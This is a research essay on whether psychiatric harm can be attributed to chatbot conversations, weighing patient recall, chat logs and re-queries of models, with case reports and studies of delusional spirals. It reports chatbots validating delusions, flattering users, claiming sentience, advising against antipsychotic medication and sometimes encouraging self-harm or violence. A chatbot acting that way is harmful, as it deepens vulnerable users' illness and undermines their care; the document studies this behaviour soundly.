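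Doctors, lawyers and journalists can all ask leading questions. "Did ChatGPT tell you to take it?" already contains the product, the instruction and the cause, so a tired patient only has to say yes. If the patient instead brings up ChatGPT in reply to an open question, such as "Where did you get the idea?", the answer is much stronger evidence. An investigator should therefore record the question along with the answer, though published case reports rarely have room for both.

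The user may also have gone over the events with a chatbot before anyone else asked about them. One person who went through a delusional episode with a chatbot later told interviewers, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." Zhou and colleagues studied something similar with 28 people, who watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. Half the design used ordinary GPT, and the other half used a version instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. People with the ordinary version sometimes asked it for details they might have missed, and they ended up with a harsher view of the intruder. The study cannot show how people would have remembered the robbery without GPT, because everyone used it. But it suggests a reason for anyone who takes a history to ask whether the patient has already discussed the events with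 a chatbot.

### Illness, intoxication and blame

What people remember of an event depends partly on how well they attended to it and how they interpreted it at the time. This is a serious problem in chatbot cases because many of the users were unwell during the conversation. A paranoid person may read a neutral reply as a coded warning and remember the warning. Regaining their judgement later doesn't help them recall the original text. Alcohol and other drugs also make memory less reliable, because an intoxicated person takes in less and has more gaps to fill afterwards.

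The wish to blame someone can distort an account even when nobody is lying. A bereaved family wants an explanation, and blaming a chatbot spares the person who died, the relatives and any doctor who missed the signs. When relatives fill gaps in their memory, the details that fit this explanation come to mind most easily. News coverage of "AI psychosis" has also given people a ready-made way to interpret their own experience. A claim for compensation adds a financial motive.

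Shame has the opposite effect, because some people would rather not admit that they took advice from a chatbot or believed it was alive. In *The Parallel Consultation*, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. They add that doctors don't yet routinely ask new patients about chatbot use. A medical record that doesn't mention a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the patient never used one.

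### Accounts that deserve more weight

An early account is usually better than a late one. In one experiment in *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience*, people recalled an average of 8.46 words after a short delay and 4.96 after a longer one. Among the words they recalled correctly, the share they could match to the right source fell from 82% to 68%. Recalling a list of words is very different from recalling a conversation, but someone who gives an early account has also had less time to read about similar cases, talk to a lawyer or hear other people's versions. The best account is something the user said before the injury, when hindsight couldn't have influenced it, such as a text message to a sister that reads "ChatGPT says I should take two".

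Detail helps if someone can check it. If Ana remembers that she asked the chatbot on the bus, just after her sister rang, the phone company's records can confirm the time of the call. Detail alone is much less convincing, because suggestive questions can make people surer of things that never happened. A very precise account may also come from someone who has reread the chat. In that case the chat is the real evidence, and the investigator should ask to see it.

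An account against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight because the speaker has no obvious reason to invent it. The Swiss patient who delayed going to hospital admitted that he had hoped ChatGPT would save him the trip, which made him look worse and the chatbot better. The bromide patient also presented the plan to give up chloride as his own. But whether a statement goes against someone's interest depends on the audience. A patient may be embarrassed to tell a doctor that he trusted a chatbot, but saying so in a lawsuit may help him win damages.

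### The 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project

The largest collection of reports from memory that researchers have analysed closely comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or their families. According to WAER (2026), its founder, Etienne Brisson, began by looking for similar stories on Reddit and inviting people to fill in an online form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around ten responses, six of which involved a death or hospital stay.

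*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed responses that the group gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, the latter mostly from close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and another rater settled disagreements. The raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102.

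The raters often disagreed before that final decision. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which takes account of the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed in 83.8% of reports on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm. Few reports mention such encouragement, so two raters who usually put "not mentioned" would agree about 71% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.838 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.44. It was a moderate 0.52 for the presence of delusions, which Morrin and colleagues attribute to short accounts written after the fact that didn't always describe how firmly the person held a belief. The raters agreed much better on some concrete events, with a kappa of 0.74 for admission to hospital. Even a kappa of 1 would show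 only that two clinicians understood the same text in the same way, not that the text was accurate.

The first-hand and second-hand reports differ sharply:

| What the report describes | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
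| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

Relatives report more than users about what happened to the person and less about what the chatbot did, as one would expect, since relatives watched the person and mostly did not see the screen. Users are also badly placed to report loss of insight, which is the inability to recognise one's own illness. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may write in about more severe or more conspicuous cases. The two sets of reports don't describe the same people, so comparing them can't show which kind of witness is more accurate.

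The form probably explains part of the pattern. The version for relatives has a direct question about whether the person withdrew from real-world relationships, and it lists isolation again among the harms to tick. None of its 13 items is about what the chatbot said. It also has no question about earlier diagnoses, and only 8.9% of the second-hand reports mention a psychiatric one, compared with 54.7% of the first-hand reports. This makes confounders hard to rule out in the second-hand reports, which are half the data.

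Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say the reports cannot establish how common such harms are or whether chatbots caused them. The respondents chose to come forward to report harm, and nobody checked their diagnoses or their stories. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, and the study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Fewer than half of the reports gave the month the harm began. The accounts may not be fully independent either, since WAER describes group members who talked to each other online and spent a lot of time poring over transcripts.

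The figure for validation, 50 of 102, could be too high, because users may remember a chatbot as more approving than it was, or too low, because relatives may never have learned what it replied. Still, the collection is useful as a signal. It gives researchers a reason to use better data to study heavy use, beliefs that the AI is conscious and chatbots that agree with everything.

### Interviews that matched the chat logs

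Some evidence suggests that people who have had delusions involving a chatbot can describe their conversations accurately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. It reports that a parallel study interviewed many of the same people and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". If this is right, it is encouraging, because memory should be least reliable in this group. Journalists had also investigated the real-life events described in some of the logs, and their reporting supported those descriptions.

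The claim about the interviews is a single sentence that gives no match rate and doesn't explain what counted as a match. It rests on *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, for which Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people, fewer than half of the 19 even if all nine were among them. According to the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and explored what people had been through and how they made sense of it in retrospect. Neither the poster nor the published summary mentions comparing the interviews with logs. The study wasn't a test of memory, though there is nothing wrong with it for its own purpose.

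A match between participants' accounts and their logs is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The participants had kept their chats and had a chance to reread them before uploading them to the research project. Many came from a support group whose members studied transcripts together. Their accounts may therefore agree with the logs because they are partly based on them. A general account is also easy to get right. A man who says that the chatbot flattered him about his physics theories will almost certainly be right if the log contains thousands of flattering messages about physics. For attribution, he would need to remember whether he or the chatbot first proposed the theory, which is much harder.

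A proper test of how well people remember chatbot conversations would be cheap. Interviewers who haven't seen the logs could ask people what the chatbot said, before those people reread anything. Someone else could then check each statement against the log and count how many it confirms, contradicts or doesn't cover. The last category needs care because logs often leave out part of a user's history, as Moore and colleagues point out. A remembered reply missing from the log may have come from a deleted chat.

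It is reasonable to assume that people can often describe the general character of a long relationship with a chatbot, but there is no good evidence yet that they can reproduce particular replies.

### What recall can support without other evidence

Memory is most reliable for the first of the five links in an attribution, that the conversation took place. People usually know whether they have consulted a chatbot about something that mattered to them, and a specific, unprompted account is reasonable evidence that they did. Memory is less reliable for when the conversation took place. Ana may be sure that she asked about her tablets but wrong about whether she asked before or after she took them, and if she asked afterwards, the attribution fails.

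Memory can support a claim about the gist of what the chatbot said, the second link, but not about the wording. People are probably right when they report "It kept telling me I had discovered something important", because that sums up many messages. "It told me to take two" is less reliable because it depends on a single sentence, and the person may have forgotten a condition attached to it.

Reliance is hard to establish because it depends on the user's testimony about why they acted, and the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggests that people often lose track of where an idea came from. Other evidence can show that Ana took two tablets, but only she can say that she did so because of the reply, and she may sincerely believe this even if the idea was her own.

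Memory of the symptoms and their order can help a doctor with the fourth link, from the act to the injury, but the diagnosis has to come from examinations and tests. Ana can't remember what she would have done without the conversation, so she can only guess, and knowing that she broke her wrist may influence her answer. It is more useful to ask what she did the last time she missed a tablet.

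## What a transcript adds, and what it leaves open

With a transcript, nobody has to remember what the chatbot said. If the bromide patient's doctors had had one, they could have read his question and the reply to find out whether the remark about cleaning came from ChatGPT. Doctors have since published several cases of psychosis in which somebody read the chat record. These cases document the conversation far better than the bromide report does, but it is still hard to say how much of the illness the conversation caused.

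### A search for a dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who came to believe that she could use ChatGPT to talk to her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She had no history of psychosis, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She started using the chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, after a 36-hour sleep deficit from being on call. During another sleepless night she pressed it to "unlock" information about her brother, and several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

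Her doctors reviewed extensive logs from the period before this admission, which contained details that a summary from memory would probably have lost. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her real brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Someone who saw only some of these messages could conclude either that the chatbot had behaved responsibly or that it had talked her into psychosis.

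The order of events is also informative. Ms. A was already looking for an AI copy of her brother, which she thought he might have meant her to discover, so ChatGPT encouraged an idea that she had brought to it. The chatbot may still have helped turn an odd hope into a delusion. She lost sleep on call before she had used the chatbot, and that lost sleep is a confounder because it could explain both her strange question and her illness. She spent the next sleepless night using the chatbot, so that night belongs at least partly to the causal path from conversation to injury.

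Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of the patient's delusions. This fairly describes how the delusions took shape. But the logs cannot show whether she would have stayed well without the chatbot, given the same stimulant and lack of sleep.

Her relapse gives some evidence on that point. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, and she went back to ChatGPT. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after air travel had left her short of sleep, the delusion about her brother returned and she spent three more days in hospital. Because her medication, sleep and chatbot use had all changed, it is hard to treat the relapse as what drug-safety reviewers call a rechallenge, where a suspected cause is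 reintroduced to see whether the reaction returns.

Pierre and colleagues write that the second episode arose "largely without encouragement from ChatGPT", and that this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The argument is good because the same person developed much the same delusion without the same encouragement. However, the only logs they mention reviewing are from before the first admission, so the statement about the relapse may rest on the patient's own account. A first episode may also make a person more prone to another, in which case the relapse does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first.

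### Strong encouragement and a likelier cause

ChatGPT gave much stronger encouragement in a British case described in Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (June 2026). A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept a total of about five hours over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He gave his doctors the transcript of his ChatGPT conversation, which began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department.

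When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness right now". When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It suggested branding for his spiritual message. It also sensibly advised him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

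Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of his illness, although most people who read these replies would probably blame ChatGPT. They call the extent of the chatbot's contribution "speculative." He took the drugs before the conversation began, and both drug use and lack of sleep are associated with mania in people who never talk to a chatbot. The paper is not quite consistent, because its conclusion describes chatbot use as one of several factors in his deterioration, but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

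The transcript gives much stronger support to a narrower claim, that the chatbot's advice influenced the man's decision to refuse olanzapine, an antipsychotic. When doctors prescribed it in the emergency department, he declined it and told them that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript contains advice against olanzapine. He gave his reason at the time, and the doctors could later compare it with the transcript. Few cases will have better evidence of reliance, since this evidence does not depend on a memory from months afterwards.

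Even in this case, the man might have refused olanzapine the first time without ChatGPT. He declined it again during a later stay in a private hospital, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use. The first refusal was also brief, and he agreed to take the drug once he was on the ward.

Shah and Morrin call the transcript "complete", but they also write that ChatGPT may have learned to be so supportive in a separate chat they could not see. Both statements can be true if "complete" means every message in a single conversation. They write that the last part of the chat "likely" took place after he arrived at the emergency department, which suggests that their copy lacked reliable timestamps.

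### Thousands of messages, and a case with none

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a short conference abstract, describes a 13-year-old girl who fell ill with cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. After a week, her parents took her to an emergency department, where she had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

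This log is valuable because it shows that the conversations began long before the week of illness, and because it does not depend on a confused child's memory. But Aquilina quotes none of the chatbot's messages and does not name the product. It is also unclear from the abstract whether clinicians read the thousands of messages or relied on the parents' account.

Other factors could explain the girl's manic episode. She had a family history of mood disorders and had been anxious and depressed before. She probably had a viral illness, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and her diagnosis was bipolar disorder, which can cause a manic episode like hers without any chatbot. But she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so it could have contributed by keeping her awake, whatever it said.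 The times of the messages would help to test this, but the abstract does not include them.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case but mentions no transcript. The patient, a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis, was not responding well to an antipsychotic. He spent hours every day with a chatbot he called Noah, which reportedly validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned about the conversations, so the quoted words may be the patient's own. The report therefore relies on the recall of someone who was psychotic at the time.

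The doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, and over about three months his delusions weakened. His improvement supports the idea that missed doses had held back his recovery, but it does not show that Noah was the reason he missed them. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot's influence a "likely contributor" and accept that he may have had other reasons, such as his lack of insight into his illness. He and the team also drew up a safety plan that included deleting his chat history. Deleting it may well have been good for him, but unless somebody saved a copy first, it also destroyed the best evidence of what Noah had told him.

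People who summarise cases can easily lose the distinction between those with a log and those without one. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, list 35 "cases", many of which are reviews or commentaries. Their table has columns for the patient's vulnerabilities, the timing and the supposed mechanism, but none for whether anyone read the conversation. Noah's advice therefore looks as well established as the messages in Ms. A's logs. The entry for the bromide case reads "Chatbot-generated medical misinformation led to toxic exposure", which the doctors who treated the man never established.

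### The logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues published the largest analysis of logs from people who reported psychological harm. Its 19 participants came from a support group, an open survey and referrals by journalists, and their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, a version of Google's Gemini, to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context.

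By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

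To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.613, and the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.566. These are respectable figures for such subjective judgements. But in the randomly chosen half of the messages, the model applied the code being checked 49 times and the human majority applied it 25 times, so the percentages for at least some codes are probably too high. For the most sensitive codes, the researchers reviewed every flagged message. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages that the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts.

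The paper gives two different rates at which the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after such messages. In the March 2026 version, the rate is 17% in the text, but 33.3% in a figure and a third in the introduction. Moore and colleagues give 33.3% in their online summary of the version later published at a conference. In the same summary, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the 17% in the text may be that number in the wrong place. The higher rate is the better one to use, but it still depends partly on the model's labels because the researchers checked only samples of the chatbots' replies.

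The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily and came to no harm, so it cannot establish that constant flattery made these 19 people ill. The same chatbots may have flattered millions of others just as much. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes describe behaviour that also occurs in ordinary conversations. They also left out logs with no sign of delusions, which makes sense for describing delusional conversations but makes it impossible to estimate from their data how often flattery is harmless.

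Even within the logs, the direction of influence is often unclear. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who already intend to have a long conversation may be more likely to turn to romance.

One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. A log can hardly establish timing more firmly, but it cannot show whether the person would have lived without the conversation, the question that matters most to a family or a court.

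### Missing chats, memory and settings

The logs from the 19 participants range from 125 to 121,415 messages, and five consist of a single conversation. An investigator who has only one conversation cannot tell whether the user discussed the same subject elsewhere, or whether a delusion that seems to begin on the first page began months earlier.

The type of file also matters. ChatGPT's official export is structured data, which let Moore and colleagues see the exact model and time of each message. The PDF and Word files that some participants sent instead had no message times. Moore and colleagues say the model was unknown for nine participants, but their table leaves it blank for only eight, all of whom sent PDF or Word files. Those eight sent only about 6% of the messages, so the gap hardly affects the totals, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute an injury to one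 of their conversations.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected full exports from 300 users, who had used their right under European data protection law to obtain them. Besides messages, times and models, an export could include files the user had uploaded and a list of replies the user had rated. Ratings could be useful evidence of what someone thought of a piece of advice before the injury. Other companies' exports may contain less. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) warns that the completeness and detail of exported data differ between platforms and change over time.

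A printed transcript can also leave out replies that the user saw. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which gains a new branch whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for another reply. To get a readable text, Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch and drop the others. Suppose Ana, the invented patient who doubled her blood-pressure tablets, did not like the first reply and asked for another. If the first reply told her to double up and the second told her to skip the missed tablet, a transcript that follows the latest branch will show only the good advice, even if she acted on the first reply.

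Deleted chats are harder to deal with because they leave no obvious gap. People delete conversations for ordinary reasons, such as embarrassment or a doctor's advice. Users may also remove parts of the logs they share with researchers. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, participants could redact sensitive passages before submitting their chats. That is a reasonable protection, but those passages are often the ones an investigator would need. An investigator should ask directly about deletions, and should not take a conversation's absence from the log as proof that it never happened.

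Some influences on a reply never appear in the conversation. One is ChatGPT's memory across chats, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, according to Morrin and colleagues. Since then, a reply that looks like spontaneous flattery may reflect something the user said weeks earlier. Exports can also contain hidden messages, usually instructions or background material from the system, which the user never saw but which may have affected the reply.

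Transcripts from companion apps are harder to interpret because users can create the character they talk to. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and notes that these record what was said but not the settings users or platforms had chosen. If a character tells a teenager that it loves her, the transcript alone may not show whether the company designed it to do so, another user wrote it that way or she asked for it herself. The difference matters greatly for blame but less for attribution, since she read the same words in each case.

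### Excerpts and authenticity

Most readers of a published case see only a few lines of the transcript. For their report on Ms. A, Pierre and colleagues reviewed extensive logs but print only a handful of phrases, without explaining how they chose them. Moore and colleagues wrongly state that this report did not analyse her transcripts. Shah and Morrin print many more quotations, but they call them "demonstrative highlights" of the chatbot's affirming replies, so readers cannot tell from the table how often ChatGPT gave its more sensible advice.

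Selecting the worst passages makes a chatbot's usual behaviour look worse than it is, even if every quotation is accurate. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took harmful stretches from the logs of 18 users and gave the users' messages to various models, along with the original conversation up to that point. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The researchers expected this difference because they had chosen the conversations for being harmful.

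An excerpt also omits what led up to it. In *DelusionEval*, when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added before it. A reader who sees only the last page might blame a single bad reply, when the length and content of the conversation had made such a reply more likely.

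Earlier messages may also change what later ones mean. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. In a log like that, the same sentence could be part of a story early on and a statement of sincere belief months later. An investigator who searches for alarming phrases will find both and may not be able to tell them apart.

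The clinical reports barely discuss whether transcripts are authentic. Anyone can edit a Word file, or the text of an official export, before handing it over. A screenshot may be genuine but cropped to leave out the instruction that produced the reply, such as a request to play a reckless doctor. Someone else may also have been typing, since relatives share computers and parents know their children's passwords.

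None of this is a reason to assume that patients forge their logs, and a treating doctor doesn't need to investigate. For a published attribution, some simple checks would help. Someone other than the patient could watch the export or open the conversation in the patient's account. The investigator could also compare the log with outside events, as journalists did for some of the 19 users. The company's own copy would be a better check, and lawyers can sometimes obtain it in a lawsuit.

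### From the words to the injury

An authentic transcript that includes the relevant conversation can establish that the conversation took place and what the chatbot said. It can also provide evidence of reliance. A message such as "I took two, like you said" is much stronger evidence than a recollection a month later, because the user wrote it before knowing the outcome. A series of practical follow-up questions also suggests that the user was acting on the advice. But many people close the app after receiving advice, and a log that ends there does not show what they did next, if anything.

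With long conversations, researchers can look for influence statistically. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same study of 19 users to test whether the chatbots' messages helped to predict what the users wrote later. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In the researchers' statistical model, every message that did so gives a push towards more delusional messages, and the push fades with each turn. For a user's next message, the calculation is roughly:

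log-odds of endorsing a delusion = user's baseline + push from the chatbot's earlier messages + push from the user's own earlier messages

The researchers then removed the chatbot's push from the equation, and the remaining terms explained the users' messages less well. The test statistic for the difference was 2,988, and about 8 would have been enough for statistical significance. On average, the chatbot's push added 0.38 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The push from the user's own earlier messages added almost the same amount, 0.39.

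Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. This influence on itself was stronger than its influence on users, and it lasted longer than any other effect in the model. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a person may start a delusion and the chatbot may then keep it going.

This is the best evidence so far that chatbots affect what deluded users write, but it does not prove that they do. Suppose a man becomes manic overnight. His questions get stranger, the chatbot starts to agree with what they imply, and an hour later he states the belief outright. The chatbot's agreement came before his statement and would help predict it, although the mania led to both. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors like this could affect their results, and that their labels describe the content of messages, not what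 anyone believed. An experiment would be more convincing, but nobody can ethically try to make people delusional.

The result also describes 19 people as a group, all of whom had become ill. It cannot show that any one of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Such studies follow people from before they fall ill, and could compare users who became ill with similar users who did not.

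For a single patient, most of the evidence about what would have happened without the chatbot is outside the chat log: earlier episodes, sleep, drugs, and what the person did in similar situations before. Even if the bromide patient's chat were found and showed him saying he had ordered the sodium bromide, his doctors would still have to guess whether he would have found it through a search engine without ChatGPT.

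## Asking the chatbot again to reconstruct what it said

The bromide patient's doctors had no chat to read, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This was a re-query, in which someone asks a chatbot a similar question afterwards to see what it might have said. A re-query takes a minute and costs nothing, so it is a tempting replacement for a missing transcript.

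### What the chloride question can show

The doctors' test shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could name bromide when someone asked about replacing chloride. This answers one objection to the patient's story, that no chatbot would mention such an obscure chemical.

The doctors asked ChatGPT a chemistry question to which bromide is a correct answer. A model trained on some chemistry would probably give that answer whether or not it had ever suggested bromide to someone planning a meal, so the result does not show that ChatGPT named bromide to this patient, or ever did so in a conversation about food. A better test of the patient's account would have been to ask for something to put on food instead of table salt, because bromide would have been a striking answer to that question.

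The doctors may also have tested the wrong version, since they thought he had used either 3.5 or 4.0. They paraphrase their question and the reply and do not say when or how many times they asked, so a reader cannot tell whether bromide came up on the first try or the fifth. To their credit, they present the test modestly.

### One reply, and twenty

Suppose the doctors had put the right question to the right version once, and the reply had recommended bromide. The 95% interval for how often that version would give such a reply, meaning the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, would run from 2.5% to 100%. The usual convention sets the lower limit at the rate that would produce such a result 2.5% of the time, which for a single try is 2.5%. The upper limit is 100% because a model that always recommended bromide would have given the same result.

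Failing to get the reply is also weak evidence unless the investigator tries many times. If the chatbot gives the reply at a rate p, the chance of never seeing it in 20 independent tries is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that 20 failures leave open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

If 20 tries don't produce the reply, the chatbot might still give it in about one conversation in seven. This is a one-sided 95% limit; the two-sided convention behind the 2.5% figure gives 16.8%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the one-sided limit, an investigator needs 299 tries that all fail to produce the reply.

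In the invented case of Ana, who doubled her blood-pressure tablets, the chatbot had a 7% chance of beginning its reply with "take". If an investigator asked it the same question 20 more times, there would be about a 23% chance (0.93²⁰) that none of the replies began that way.

Even a reliably low rate of dangerous answers does not rule out that the chatbot gave one to the injured person. If 10,000 people ask about a missed tablet and 1% get dangerous advice, those 100 people are more likely than the others to see a doctor.

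### How far a re-query should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine a re-query with the patient's own account. Suppose Ana reports that the chatbot told her to take two tablets, and that people are four times as likely to report this when it happened as when it did not. Suppose also that the investigator has no idea how often the chatbot gives this advice, and so treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Those rates average 50%, so the odds that the chatbot gave Ana this advice are even before her report and 4 to 1 after it, which makes her account 80% likely to be true.

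A re-query changes the estimated rate. From this starting point, if the chatbot gives the bad advice k times in n tries, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), and

odds that Ana is right = 4 × estimate / (1 − estimate)

If the chatbot gives no bad advice in 20 tries, the estimate is 1/22 and the odds that she is right fall to 4/21, a probability of 16%.

That calculation assumes that the re-query uses the same wording, model version, earlier messages and settings as Ana's conversation. If these conditions differ, the results may provide no information about her chat, and the estimate should stay at 50%. The table's last column gives the probabilities for an investigator who thinks there is an even chance that the conditions match.

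| Bad advice in the re-query | Ana is right, if conditions match | Ana is right, if there is an even chance that they match |
|---|---|---|
| No re-query | 80% | 80% |
| 1 of 1 | 89% | 85% |
| 0 of 20 | 16% | 60% |
| 10 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 of 20 | 99% | 91% |

A single positive reply raises the probability of Ana's account by at most nine percentage points. Twenty negative replies are strong evidence against her account if the conditions match those of the original conversation, but much weaker evidence if they may not. These probabilities also depend on the starting assumptions. An investigator who initially thinks the chatbot gives this advice only 1% of the time would assign Ana's account a probability of about 4% before any re-query, and no single reply should then raise it close to 80%.

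The bromide test deserves less weight than the "1 of 1" row, because the doctors' question was probably not the patient's.

### The effect of the earlier conversation

The easiest way to ask the chatbot again is to open a new chat, but the injured person may have been far into a long conversation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, measured how much the earlier conversation can affect a model's replies. A researcher had played a depressed and withdrawn user called Lee in a long conversation with GPT-5, during which Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent the same 12 test messages to five models after none of that conversation, after its first 50 turns and after all 116. Each model received the earlier replies as if it had written them. Human raters scored four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion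 as true, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present).

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. When a test message brought up consciousness, GPT-4o denied having any in a new chat but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies as the history grew. For a user like Lee, asking again in a new chat would make GPT-4o look safer than it was and the other two look less safe. Investigators therefore cannot assume they know whether a new chat makes a model look safer or less safe than it was.

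The study is weaker because Nicholls and colleagues generated only one reply for almost every combination of model, history and message, and because the raters knew how much history had come before each reply. When the researchers generated five more replies for one combination, Grok 4.1 Fast affirmed veiled suicidal thoughts in four of them and hedged in the fifth. GPT-4o's rise is so large that chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the exact scores could easily differ if the study were repeated.

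Small changes in wording also changed the replies. When the researchers sent Grok a declaration of romantic love in a new chat, it replied that it had no emotions. When they added a name for the chatbot and a mention of shared discoveries, it declared love in return. An investigator who tidies up a patient's question may remove the detail that produced the original reply.

Even replaying the full preceding conversation may not reproduce what the chatbot said. *DelusionEval* replayed real users' chats to GPT-4o and got far fewer delusional replies than the originals contained. Some of that drop occurred because the chats had been selected for harmful content, but Moore and colleagues also suggest that the replay may have lacked things that shaped the original replies, such as hidden instructions, memories from other chats or the exact variant of the model. Attribution cases have the same selection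 problem, because investigators usually examine a conversation only after something has gone wrong. Even a properly conducted replay will therefore tend to produce milder replies than the original.

### The effect of the version and the interface

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model without using the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the API and the app give the same results. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic experiences and similar subjects. Another language model played the user. Half the conversations went through the API. For the other half, research assistants copied each message by hand into ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones.

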